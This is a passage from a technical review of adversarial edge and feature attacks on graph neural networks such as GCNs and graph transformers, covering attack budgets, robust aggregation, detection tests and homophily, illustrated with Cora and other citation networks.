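where DIS measures how much the class probabilities that a GCN predicts for the two nodes differ. The score multiplies what the edge carries by how much of it arrives. Fang and colleagues also prove that targets with few edges are easier to attack, that low-degree nodes do more harm when linked to a target, and that dissimilar nodes do more harm than similar ones. The proofs assume a one-layer GCN, features that simply encode each node's label, and neighbours that mostly share the target's label. The two results about degree also assume that all the new neighbours are equally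 harmful apart from their degree.

They tested the score with test-time attacks on 1,000 random papers from each of three citation networks, including Pubmed, which covers medical papers. The attacker could add as many edges as the target paper already had. One attack added the edges with the highest noise scores. Another used the score to shortlist five candidates for each permitted edge, then chose the candidates that most reduced the predicted probability of the true class.

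| Attack on a GCN | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest noise score | 74.7% | 62.2% | 90.7% |
| Noise shortlist, then largest drop in probability | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Nettack, edges only | 90.4% | 83.4% | 96.8% |

The shortlist is tiny compared with the thousands of edges Nettack considers for each target, yet it contained enough harmful edges to outperform Nettack on all three networks. So propagation weight times dissimilarity seems to identify most of the edges that matter. It is weaker as a complete attack, probably because it ignores which way a new neighbour pushes the prediction and how the edges combine.

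The formula also fits some architectures better than others. Against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns its neighbour weights, attacks using the noise score alone succeeded on only 46.3% of the Cora targets, but on Citeseer they succeeded almost as often as against the GCN. The number of permitted edges grew with degree, so the experiment did not test whether low-degree targets are easier to attack with a fixed number of edges.

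A single new edge can change the prediction even for a high-degree node. Chen and colleagues found this for a Cora paper of degree 12, although every node within two edges of it shared its label. In NetFense, the private-label margin fell by 0.167 in the group of nodes with the lowest degrees and by about 0.5 or more in the three higher groups. The drop was larger at higher degrees, contrary to the expected pattern, because Hsieh and Li were trying to bring margins to zero rather than as low as possible, so margins that started higher had further to fall.

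### Does message passing amplify a change?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* that the adjacency matrix can amplify adversarial changes as they spread from node to node. In their formulation, changing the edges by $\Delta_A$ adds $\Delta_A X W$ to the first hidden layer, and changing the features by $\Delta_X$ adds $A \Delta_X W$.

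This notation uses the adjacency matrix without dividing by degrees. In such a network, each node would add up its neighbours' features instead of averaging them. A changed word would reach every neighbour at full strength, and the total change would grow with the number of neighbours, so "amplify" would be accurate for features as well as edges. The GCN divides by degrees, which makes a large difference.

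Mafi and colleagues supply the relevant result. They consider a GCN with $L$ layers and no ReLU, and look for the feature change that shifts the outputs most:

$$\max_{\Delta X}\; \|\hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2 \le \gamma$$

The constraint limits the sum of squared changes over all entries of the feature matrix. The best attack moves every node's features in the same direction, by a distance proportional to the square root of the node's degree. The paper calls this a separation principle because the learned weights alone determine the direction, while the graph determines the relative distances.

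The largest shift the attacker can achieve is $\lambda_1\mu_1\gamma$, where $\lambda_1$ measures how much the weights can stretch a change and $\mu_1$ measures how much propagation along the edges can. For the normalised matrix of a GCN, $\mu_1$ is 1 for any graph and any number of layers, so propagation cannot increase the total size of a feature change.

This limit applies to the total, so one node can still receive more than any single node sent. For example, suppose an attacker moves the features of a hub and its nine neighbours, which have no other edges, by one unit in the same direction. After one averaging step, the hub's features have moved by about 2.1 units and each neighbour's by about 0.72, while the sum of squares has dropped from 10 to about 9.2. The attacker had to change all ten nodes to do this, and a single flipped word can never reach any node with more than its original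 strength.

The same theorem explains why degree matters differently in feature attacks on the whole graph. Mafi and colleagues put the largest changes on high-degree nodes, while Fang and colleagues find that linking a target to low-degree nodes does the most harm. These results are compatible because a high-degree node influences many others, which helps shift all the outputs at once, but a single target gives more weight to a neighbour with few other edges.

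The theorem omits the ReLU, but its limit on propagation still holds with the ReLU included, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. Mafi and colleagues also claim that $\lambda_1\gamma$ is an upper bound on the damage in the full network, which is not true in general. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units with weights +1 and −1, and the network adds their outputs. The outputs cancel without a ReLU, so no feature change has any effect, but with a ReLU they do not cancel, and a feature change can alter the sum.

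They also report a largest eigenvalue of 2.2 to 2.3 for the normalised adjacency matrices of three networks of university web pages, which conflicts with the theorem because its symmetric matrix cannot have an eigenvalue above 1. These figures must come from a different matrix, possibly one that keeps the direction of the hyperlinks. The limit would not apply to that matrix, and a change to a page that many others draw on could spread to all of them and add up to more than the original change. The value reported for the citation networks, about 1, is consistent with the theorem.

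The theorem covers only feature changes, and Mafi and colleagues leave edge changes as an open question. But the attacked graph's own normalised matrix can't enlarge what passes through it either, so the advantage of an edge must lie in what it carries and which nodes it reaches. In the example, a flipped word carries a score of 0.05 and a new edge carries a score of −1. The attacker can also choose that score from thousands of existing papers and deliver it directly to the target, without relying on the target's current neighbours.

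### Can feature changes imitate an edge?

If edges owe their strength to the features they carry, an attacker should be able to produce the same effect by changing features directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, offer a theorem to this effect. It concerns the simplified graph convolution (SGC), a GCN without a ReLU that computes $\hat{A}^K X\Theta$, where $K$ is the number of averaging steps and $\Theta$ contains the learned weights. For any change to the edges, they say, some change to the features gives the same outputs:

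$$\Delta X = (\hat{A}^{+})^K(\hat{A}')^K X - X$$

The pseudo-inverse $\hat{A}^{+}$ undoes the averaging as far as possible. The formula is exact if $\hat{A}$ has a true inverse. Otherwise the theorem can fail, even though Wang, Luo and colleagues state it for every edge change. For example, two papers that cite each other and have no other links receive the same average, so their outputs are identical whatever words they contain. If an attacker links one of them to a third paper, the two outputs will generally differ, which no change to the features could achieve.

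The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the feature change. Averaging smooths out differences between neighbours, and reversing it can require large changes. The earlier example shows how large. Suppose the target's two neighbours have no other edges, and the attacker links the target to one isolated paper with a score of −1. The target's average falls to 0.5, the isolated paper's average rises to 0, and the neighbours' averages stay at 1. To get all four averages without the new edge, the attacker must give these papers the following scores:

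| Paper | Original score | Score needed | Word flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Each of the two neighbours | 1 | −0.5 | 30 |
| Isolated paper | −1 | 0 | 20 |

Reproducing the effect of one changed edge exactly therefore takes 110 flips. The target's words have to become more favourable to its true topic, to keep the neighbours' averages at 1 while the neighbours' own words become less favourable to that topic. An attacker who cares only about the target can lower its average to 0.5 with 30 flips.

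Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested the idea on Cora with several nonlinear GNNs. They changed edges at random, then used gradient descent to find feature changes that imitated the result on the original graph. For a GCN, the mean squared difference between the two sets of outputs fell from 0.30 to 0.01. The imitation was close, but the fitted features could take any value, and the edge changes were random instead of chosen for harm. They use the result to justify training GNNs against feature changes alone, which takes much less computation than searching for harmful edges. The theorem and the experiment show that feature changes of unlimited size can often do what an edge change does, but an attacker who can flip only a few word features cannot take advantage of this.

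### Replacing the average

A network that ignores edges is immune to edge attacks but more exposed to changes in the target's words. In the example, it would use only the target's own score of +1, which an attacker could erase by deleting 20 words. The averaging in message passing triples the number of changes needed, to 60. However, ignoring edges greatly reduces accuracy, as the earlier comparison of a fully connected network with a GCN showed.

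A less drastic option is to keep the edges and combine neighbours so that a few outliers cannot distort the result. Chen and colleagues argue that the GCN's weighted mean is the main source of its weakness. They use the breakdown point from statistics, which is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. For the mean of $n$ values, adding one bad value is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$. For the median it is 1/2. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, and its breakdown point is close to that share.

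Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted mean in a GCN with the median or the trimmed mean and tested the modified network on four citation networks. They report that it was more robust to edge attacks than the best existing defences, without a loss of accuracy. Since the change directly targets averaging, the suspected cause, this is good evidence that averaging contributes to the harm from changed edges.

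The breakdown point explains less about the gap between edges and features. An attacker who could change an existing neighbour's features without limit could also move the mean arbitrarily far. Features and edges differ here only because a word flip has a fixed size, while a new edge can bring in a paper whose features are already very different. There is also a limit to how different that paper can be. Geisler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* that added edges are bounded, unlike the attacks that statisticians consider in this context.

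In the example, if the network took the median of the scores instead of the mean, the target's score would stay at +1 after one or two harmful edges, whereas the mean drops to 0.5 and then 0.2. A third edge would bring both to 0. The median has a clearer advantage when the attacker can find a paper with an extreme score. One new neighbour with a score of −5 would pull the mean down to −0.5 but leave the median at +1.

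Geisler and colleagues replace the mean with a "Soft Medoid". The medoid of a group of points is the member with the smallest total distance to the others, so it is unlikely to be an outlier. Because choosing a single member makes a network hard to train with gradients, the Soft Medoid is an average that gives more weight to points near the rest of the group. They also tried a version of the median that works with gradients, but found it too slow to repeat at every layer.

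### Graph transformers

Graph transformers depart further from the GCN. Most let every node exchange information with every other node, even if no edge joins them, and learn how much attention to give each pair. To include information about edges, some models encode the shortest path between two nodes, some encode random walks or eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the graph, and some combine ordinary message passing with global attention.

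If harm from edges came only from averaging over neighbours, graph transformers should resist edge attacks better. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) attacked five of them at test time, with full knowledge of each model. Earlier attacks could not use gradients through the edge encodings, so they built smooth versions of the models that match the originals on any real graph.

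The results varied by dataset. On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which the model must assign each node to a cluster, all five transformers were more accurate than the GCN and two attention-based message-passing networks, both before the attack and under small edge attacks. On two datasets for detecting fake news, where the model classifies a whole tree of retweets, some transformers were much weaker than the GCN. Adding nodes that increased the number of edges in the graph by about 2% could halve a model's accuracy. One transformer, the Spectral Attention Network, was surprisingly robust on both fake news datasets.

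The fake-news attack attaches existing users from other retweet trees, so each new edge brings in a complete set of real features, much like a new citation on Cora. In another dataset, Reddit Threads, the graphs record who replied to whom in an online discussion, and the nodes have no features. Accuracy still fell close to zero for most of the transformers when the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges. Changing edges can therefore do harm without bringing in harmful features, if the label depends on the shape of the graph. This effect is probably less important on Cora, where the words largely determine the topic.

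Foth and colleagues attacked edges and added nodes, but they did not compare these attacks with changes to existing features, so the difference in harm between edge and feature changes remains unmeasured for transformers. They found that transformers can learn to resist harmful edges. When they trained models on attacked fake-news graphs, Graphormer, one of the weakest transformers in the earlier tests, became far more robust than a GCN trained the same way, which gained little. A transformer can learn to give a suspicious edge less attention, but a GCN cannot learn to ignore one because its neighbour weights are set by node degrees.

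## Whether one edge and one feature entry are comparable changes

Edge attacks do more damage than feature attacks when changing one edge uses as much of the attacker's budget as changing one word. The experiments of Byiringiro and colleagues suggested that roughly 6 to 20 changed words do as much damage as one changed edge, so feature attacks would be stronger if an edge used as much of the budget as 30 words. No property of a GNN determines how many word changes one edge change should count as. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, list how to balance edge and feature changes in a shared budget as an open problem.

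Even two edges need not count equally. In one version of their black-box attack, Wang and colleagues gave each edge a cost between 1 and 5 and limited both the total cost and the number of edges. On Citeseer, with the total cost limited to 20, allowing six edges instead of four did not make the attack stronger.

### Three ways of counting on Cora

The feature matrix in Télécom Paris's copy of Cora has 49,216 ones, each marking a word that appears in a paper. Cora's 5,429 citations form 5,278 undirected edges, the figure in *Interpretable Node Representation with Attribute Decoding* (2022), presumably because some pairs of papers cite each other. The average paper therefore has about 3.9 edges and 18 words.

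The number of possible changes does not explain why edges do more harm. Across the whole of Cora, an attacker can choose from slightly more word entries than pairs of papers. For a single target paper, there are more possible edge changes (2,707) than word changes (1,433). But on Citeseer, which has 3,312 papers and 3,703 words, a target has more possible word changes than edge changes, and one added edge still changed about ten times as many predictions as one flipped word in the single-change experiments of Chen and colleagues and of Mafi and colleagues.

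The table compares three ways of counting. The last column gives the number of word changes that corresponds to changing 263 edges (5% of Cora's edges).

| Way of counting | Words per edge | Words for 263 edges |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per change | 1 | 263 |
| Equal size of change in the two matrices | 2 | 526 |
| Equal percentage of existing edges and word uses | 9.3 | about 2,460 |

The second rate is 2 because an undirected edge occupies two cells of the adjacency matrix and a word occupies one cell of the feature matrix. Euclidean distance gives the same rate, since changing $k$ edges moves the adjacency matrix by $\sqrt{2k}$ and changing $m$ words moves the feature matrix by $\sqrt{m}$. Researchers usually cancel this factor. Zügner and Günnemann, for example, allow $2\Delta$ changed cells for a budget of $\Delta$ edges.

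Edges remain well ahead at both of these rates, since one added edge changed far more predictions on Cora than even five flipped words.

The comparison is less clear when changes are counted by percentage, which equates one edge with about nine words. The share of predictions changed rose from 13.0% with one word to 23.0% with five. At that pace, nine words would change about a third of predictions, still far fewer than one edge does. Five edges equate to about 47 words. In the experiments of Byiringiro and colleagues, five edge changes did more damage than 30 word changes but no more damage than 100, so at 47 words, feature attacks could be slightly weaker or slightly stronger than edge attacks.

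Percentages have the advantage of adjusting for document length. In the previous section's simplified example, changing one edge had the same effect as changing 20 words. If each paper had twice as many words and each word counted half as much, it would take 40 word changes to match one edge, and a percentage budget would also allow twice as many word changes.

But the result depends on what the percentage refers to. If it is a share of one paper's own edges and words, the rate is 18 to 3.9, or about 4.7 words per edge, because each edge counts towards both papers it connects. At that rate, changing an edge still does much more harm, as the figures for five words show. If it is a share of all cells, zeros included, the rate is close to one word per edge. *GAIM* (2024), which attacks a GNN through its node features, limits the attacker to a percentage of each node's features, set at 2% in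 one group of experiments. Two per cent of Cora's vocabulary is 28 words, more than an average paper contains.

The size of a change also depends on how a model prepares its input. Suppose that every paper near a new edge has four neighbours and 18 words. In the GCN's normalised matrix, the new edge changes the entries by a total of about 0.68, including the reduced weights of the two papers' other edges. Some models, such as GRAND, one of seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, also divide a paper's word entries by their sum. Adding one word then changes the entries by a total of about 0.11, so one edge equals about 6 words. By Euclidean distance, one edge equals about 21 words if each word goes into a different paper. One edge can therefore equal anywhere from 2 to 21 words, depending on how size is measured and how the model prepares its input.

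### Larger budgets and injected nodes

A fixed rate is also accurate only if the tenth changed word does as much harm as the first. In the *GAIM* experiments, accuracy fell and then levelled off as the attack was allowed to change a larger percentage of features, which suggests that a few features matter most. If so, multiplying the feature budget by nine does not make the attack nine times as harmful, at least for that kind of attack.

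*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) provides a rough comparison of proportional increases in edges and features. The attacker adds new nodes to the graph, with limits on the number of nodes, the edges per node and the features per node. Raising the feature limit had the least effect, and going beyond 1.5 times the original limit brought no further gain. Raising the edge limit did more, and the GCN's accuracy fell below 50% on Citeseer at twice the original limit and on Cora at 2.5 times. This suggests that extra edges do more harm than extra features even when both limits grow by the same percentage, although the starting limits also matter, because an attacker who can already give a new node all the most harmful words gains little from adding more.

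Budgets for injection attacks can also leave out features. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) gives each new node as many features as the average existing node, but counts only edges toward the budget. On Cora, an attacker could therefore choose about 18 words for each injected paper without using any of the budget.

### Budgets for real-valued features

The number of changed entries is a poor measure of an attack on real-valued features, so the budget has to limit the size of the changes. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) therefore limits the number of changed edges for structure, but the distance between the original and altered vectors for features.

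There are several ways to measure this distance. Suppose a paper has 1,433 real-valued features, and moving any of them by 1 in the harmful direction lowers the paper's score by 0.05. The table shows how far an attacker could lower the score under three limits, each set to 1.

| Quantity limited to 1 | Most harmful change | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | Any one entry by 1 | 0.05 |
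| Euclidean distance | Every entry by 0.026 | 1.9 |
| Largest change to any entry | Every entry by 1 | 72 |

The budget is nominally 1 in each row, but the damage differs by a factor of 1,433. Units also matter, because a change of 1 in a user's age is larger in years than in months. Researchers therefore need to put features on a common scale, such as standard deviations, before they set a limit. Edges in an unweighted graph do not have this problem.

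Some attacks are defined by both the number of changes and their size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022), the attacker picks $r$ nodes and $K$ features, with $rK \le \Delta$, and moves each chosen feature by a fixed amount $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the model's loss. Doubling $\lambda$ strengthens the attack without using more of $\Delta$. *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (2020) sets separate limits on the number of changed cells in the adjacency matrix, divided by the square of the number of nodes, and on the sum of absolute changes to the features. Separate limits avoid adding edge changes to feature changes, but any ranking of edge and feature attacks then depends on the limits the researcher picked.

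Mujkanovic and colleagues give advice for testing defences against feature changes, although their own experiments attack edges. For continuous features, they suggest distance limits like those in the table, and note that other kinds of data may need more complicated rules. They also recommend designing attacks for the particular defence. Their example is SVD-GCN, which simplifies both matrices before using them. Its developers tested it against Nettack's mixed edge and feature changes, but Mujkanovic and colleagues consider this weak evidence because Nettack strongly favours edges. In preliminary tests, SVD-GCN resisted feature changes little better than an ordinary GCN, even though the attack was not designed for the defence.

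Finally, they suggest comparing GNNs with a baseline that the attack cannot affect. For edge attacks, they use a network that takes only features as input. Once an attack has pushed a GNN's accuracy below that network's, a user would do better to ignore the edges, so testing stronger attacks adds little information about how useful the GNN is. For feature attacks, they recommend label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores features.

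These two baselines could also help with the choice of unit. Researchers could measure how large an edge attack must be before the GNN does worse than a features-only network, and how large a feature attack must be before it does worse than label propagation. Each figure would show how much of that kind of corruption a user could tolerate before switching to a simpler method. The two figures would still be in different units, but researchers wouldn't need to decide how many words equal one edge.

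### Tests for unnoticeable changes

If an attacker's main constraint is the risk of detection, two changes are comparable when they are equally hard to notice. Zügner and colleagues designed separate tests for edges and words.

The edge test assumes that the number of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly in proportion to $d^{-\alpha}$. It estimates $\alpha$ for the original graph, for the attacked graph and for the degrees of both graphs pooled together. If $\ell_0$, $\ell'$ and $\ell_{\text{pooled}}$ are the log-likelihoods of the three fits, the attack passes when

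$$2\left(\ell_0+\ell'-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right) < 0.004$$

A large value would mean that two separate curves describe the graphs much better than one. The threshold is so strict that the test would reject two sets of degrees 95% of the time even if they came from the same distribution.

The word test looks at which words occur together. Let $S$ be the set of words in a paper, and let $d_j$ be the number of different words that occur with word $j$ somewhere in the original network. $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together in some paper, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may add word $i$ if

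$$\sum_{j\in S}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

Words that occur with fewer other words count for more. If a paper has three words that occur with 50, 100 and 1,000 others, their weights are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, and a new word needs a total weight above 0.0155, half their sum. A new word that has occurred only with the first of the three passes with 0.02, while one that has occurred only with the other two fails with 0.011.

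The edge test strictly limits changes in degree but doesn't take into account which papers an edge joins. If two candidate papers have the same degree, linking the target to either gives the same test result, even if only one shares the target's topic. The attacker can therefore usually find a paper with a suitable degree whose features are very different from the target's, which is the most harmful property of a new edge. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) give an extreme case in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. If an attacker repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their endpoints, every node keeps its degree, so the whole graph can be rewired without changing the degree distribution.

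The word test, by contrast, stops the attacker from adding words that are out of place in the paper, such as "David" in a paper on neural networks, and these words would often mislead the model most. The attacker can still delete any word, but an average paper has only 18. The two tests therefore probably weaken feature attacks more than edge attacks.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left the degree test out of their experiments. They argue that the degree distribution is an arbitrary choice among many graph properties and has no clear connection to any one node's label. They also point to the Metattack results, in which the test barely weakened the attack.

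A closer equivalent of the word test would forbid edges between papers with little vocabulary in common. Wu and colleagues' defence deletes such edges and repaired most of the attacked predictions, so this rule would have blocked many of the harmful edges. But the attackers in those experiments did not know about the rule. When Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks to use only edges that the defence would keep, the defence lost a large part of its reported advantage, as did the other six defences they attacked. Testing edges as strictly as features would probably narrow the gap in harm between them without closing it.

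### Attacks that change the correct label

Gosch and colleagues object to counting edges for a different reason, which is that changing only a few may change a node's correct label. Researchers assume that a small attack leaves the label unchanged, just as altering a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. But most nodes have few edges, so an attacker who can change four or five may replace a node's entire neighbourhood. If the correct label depends on the neighbourhood, it may change too, in which case a model that changes its prediction hasn't made a mistake.

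Nobody can check this directly on Cora, so the researchers generated graphs whose statistical rules they knew. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. An edge joined two nodes of the same class with probability $p = 0.63\%$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q = 0.15\%$. These probabilities give each node about as many same-class and different-class edges as in Cora. Each node had 21 real-valued features, drawn from a normal distribution centered on its class average. A parameter $K$ set the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations.

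They generated ten graphs for each value of $K$ and added 1,000 test nodes to each graph, one at a time. Because they knew the rules used to generate the graphs, they could calculate the more probable class of each new node from its features, its edges and the known labels. No classifier can do better on average than choosing this class, so they treated it as the correct label. They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and recalculated the correct label. The table gives the share of nodes whose correct label changed.

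| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Changed by 1 edge | Changed by 3 edges | Changed by degree + 2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the budget from the main Nettack experiments, which is the target's degree plus two. When edges carry much of the information, this budget can change the correct label of nearly every node. Some of the apparent damage from Nettack on real networks may therefore be a reasonable response to altered evidence.

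The GNNs also made the opposite error and kept their predictions after the correct label had changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They counted the edge changes a GCN withstood, up to the target's degree, and calculated what share came after the correct label had changed. At $K = 0.5$, the share was 30.3% when they linked targets to the other-class nodes with the most similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN with label propagation reduced the 30.3% to 20.9%.

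They found a similar pattern on Cora-ML, where they could not calculate correct labels. They linked each target to papers with similar features from a single other class. Half of the papers with only one original edge kept their predicted class through more than ten such additions. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful edge instead, and usually needed only one to change a prediction. Both results fit the algebra in the previous section, where the harm from an edge depends on the features it brings in.

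One reply is that a paper on genetic algorithms is still about genetic algorithms however many false citations link it to neural network papers, so a model that changes its answer is wrong, and its user suffers the consequences. This is a good argument for counting the prediction as damage. But the model's only input is the words and edges it is given. If these now point to neural networks, the error comes from the data, and a better model could avoid it only by detecting the false edges. Gosch and colleagues therefore cast more doubt on the idea that GNNs have a special weakness than on the claim that edge attacks do damage.

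### Feature changes and the correct label

Gosch and colleagues attacked only edges, but their model also allows a calculation for features. Take the logarithm of the odds that a node belongs to its original class. Adding an edge to a node of the other class, or removing one to a node of the same class, lowers this quantity by

$$\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

Moving the node's features by $\delta$ standard deviations straight towards the other class lowers it by $K\delta$. Changing one edge therefore has the same effect as moving the features $1.44/K$ standard deviations in that direction. This equivalence follows from how much information each input carries.

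If an attacker moves the features by the full distance between the class averages, $\delta$ equals $K$ and the log-odds fall by $K^2$. This is less than the effect of one edge at $K = 1$, but at $K = 3$ it is 9, as much as the effect of six edges. Feature changes can therefore also alter the correct label, and do so more easily when features are more informative.

The same could happen on Cora. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that the dictionary does not exclude topic names, and that 1,145 papers (42.3%) contain their own label. Replacing that word with the name of another topic changes only two feature entries but removes or alters much of the evidence for the paper's topic. Even Nettack's inconspicuous additions may change that evidence substantially. One of Cora's seven topics is probabilistic methods, and the words Nettack most often changed in neural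 network papers included "probabilistic", "Bayesian" and "inference". A reader who found all three added to a short abstract might reasonably reclassify the paper.

This objection applies especially to large feature budgets. Matching five edge changes by percentage takes 47 feature changes. The average paper has 18 words, so at least 29 of those changes must add false words, which would outnumber the words the paper originally had. Five new edges would also outnumber the average paper's 3.9 real ones. With budgets of this size, neither kind of attack clearly measures model error.

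Comparing single changes is cleaner. In the synthetic graphs, one edge changed the correct label of at most 14.3% of nodes, at $K = 0.1$, where the features carry almost no information. On Cora, one added edge changed 79.6% of predictions. The difference is not explained by Chen and colleagues choosing the most harmful edge for each paper, because in the synthetic model every edge to the other class has the same effect on the correct label. The 14.3% is only a rough guide for Cora, which has seven topics and real text. Subtracting it would leave about 65% of predictions changed in error by one edge, compared with 13.0% by one word if all of the word's changes were errors.

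## Falling homophily in attacked graphs

In the simplified GCN, the harm from a new edge depends on the features that arrive through it. The homophily explanation also predicts which edges do the most harm. When most of a paper's neighbours share its topic, averaging strengthens the evidence for that topic, while a false citation to a paper on another topic adds contrary evidence. If edge attacks work this way, effective attacks should add edges between nodes of different classes or remove edges between nodes of the same class, and removing the mismatched edges should repair the predictions.

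For an attack on a single node, the relevant measure is homophily near that node. The version of Cora that Zhu and colleagues use has 5,069 edges and a homophily of 0.804, and adding one false edge lowers that homophily by less than 0.0002. But if the edge connects a paper on another topic to one whose four neighbours all share its topic, the latter's share of same-topic neighbours falls from 100% to 80%.

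### The theorem for homophilous graphs

Zhu and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that effective edge attacks must reduce homophily. The model is a two-layer linear GNN whose averages weight a node and its neighbours equally. There are $C$ classes, and a node's features are its label plus uniform noise. A share $h$ of every node's neighbours belongs to its own class, and the rest are divided equally among the other classes. The training nodes and the nodes near them all have degree $d$, every class has at least one training node, and the model fits the training labels perfectly.

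The attacker then makes one change at test time, involving a target of degree $d$ and a second node of degree $g$, called the gambit, which the model classifies correctly. The theorem applies if homophily is at least as high as in a randomly wired graph ($h \ge 1/C$). The target's margin then falls only if the attacker links the target to a node of another class or cuts its link to a node of its own class. Changing the target's own edges also does more harm than changing edges further away.

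The result follows from the sign of one expression, which rearranges a term in the proof:

$$\frac{1}{d+1}+\frac{1}{g+1}\left(1+g\,\frac{hC-1}{C-1}\right)$$

If the expression is positive, a link to the gambit pushes the target towards the gambit's class. The first fraction comes from the gambit's own features, which enter the target's average in the first layer. The rest comes from the features that the gambit has aggregated from itself and its neighbours by the second layer. When $h \ge 1/C$, no term is negative, so linking the target to a gambit from another class always does harm, and linking it to one from its own class always helps.

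With seven classes, $h=0.8$ and degrees of 4, the expression equals about 1.01, of which 0.61 comes from the gambit's neighbours.

The proof leaves out dilution, because it assumes that a new edge does not change the weights of the old ones. In the earlier example with 20-word papers, dilution caused half the harm from the first false edge.

### Falls in homophily that do little harm

Zhu and colleagues point out that some changes reduce homophily without being effective attacks. In a two-layer model, a false edge three steps from the target cannot affect the target's prediction. An edge next to the target may lower the margin too little to change the predicted class. In a real network, a false edge may also link the target to a paper on another topic that happens to contain words suited to the target's topic.

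The damage an attack does depends on which edges it changes. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) let each of two training-time attacks change up to 25% of the edges in Cora. DICE, which removes same-class edges and adds cross-class edges at random, lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.7% to 76.2%. Metattack, which searches for harmful changes, lowered it to 53.1%.

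The difference in homophily is probably too small to explain why random edges have a weaker effect. If homophily starts at 0.804, adding 25% more edges, all between classes, would lower it to about 0.64. Making the same number of changes, but with half adding edges between classes and half removing edges within classes, would lower it to about 0.68. One proposed reason random edges have a weaker effect is that they disturb training and test nodes alike.

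### Node degree in heterophilous graphs

If nodes mostly link to other classes, $hC-1$ is negative, and a gambit's neighbours count as evidence against its own class. Whether they outweigh the gambit's own features depends on the two degrees.

In a graph with five classes where no edge joins nodes of the same class, an attacker could link a target with 10 neighbours to a gambit from the target's own class. If the gambit has two neighbours, the expression is about 0.26, so the link still pushes the target towards its own class. If the gambit has 10 neighbours, the expression is −0.05, and the link does harm even though it raises homophily, because the gambit brings in many neighbours from other classes.

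For this reversal, the target's degree must be above $C-2$, and the gambit's degree must satisfy

$$g \ge \frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}$$

which gives at least 7 in the example. Homophily must also be low enough, and the limit depends on both degrees. If either node has few neighbours, the harmful changes are the same as in a homophilous graph.

The reversal seems rare in practice. Zhu and colleagues studied part of the patent network Snap Patents, with five classes, a homophily of 0.134 and an average degree of about 5. At that homophily, the formula predicts no reversal for a target with 10 neighbours. For a target with 50, it predicts one only if the gambit has at least 17 neighbours. Nettack almost always chose gambits with one or two neighbours, and never one with more than five.

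### Which edges attackers choose

To test the theorem on real data, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack change one edge per target and examined the changes that worked. All of these were made directly at the target. The table compares them with edges placed at random, assuming classes of equal size. FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes and a homophily of 0.531.

| Network | Effective changes | Additions | Increased heterophily, true labels | Increased heterophily, predicted labels | Random edges joining different classes |
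|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Snap Patents | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% | 80% |

The three citation networks fit the theorem. Hundreds of changes without an exception are very unlikely to be chance, although a high share alone would not be remarkable, since most random pairs of papers also have different topics.

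On FB100 and Snap Patents, Nettack linked targets to nodes with a different true label no more often than random choice would. However, a GCN trained on the clean graph put these new neighbours in a different class from the target. This nearly follows from Nettack's method, which uses a GCN to find the edge that lowers the margin most, but it still helps narrow down the explanation. The model is not given the true labels of unlabelled neighbours, so an edge does harm when the model places the neighbour in a different class from the target. On Cora, the predicted and true classes usually match.

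Wu and colleagues found that attackers also tend to link nodes whose features differ. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains both patterns with an example in which a node's neighbours vote on its class. If $n_1$ neighbours belong to the correct class and $n_2$ to another, the confidence in the correct class is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$.

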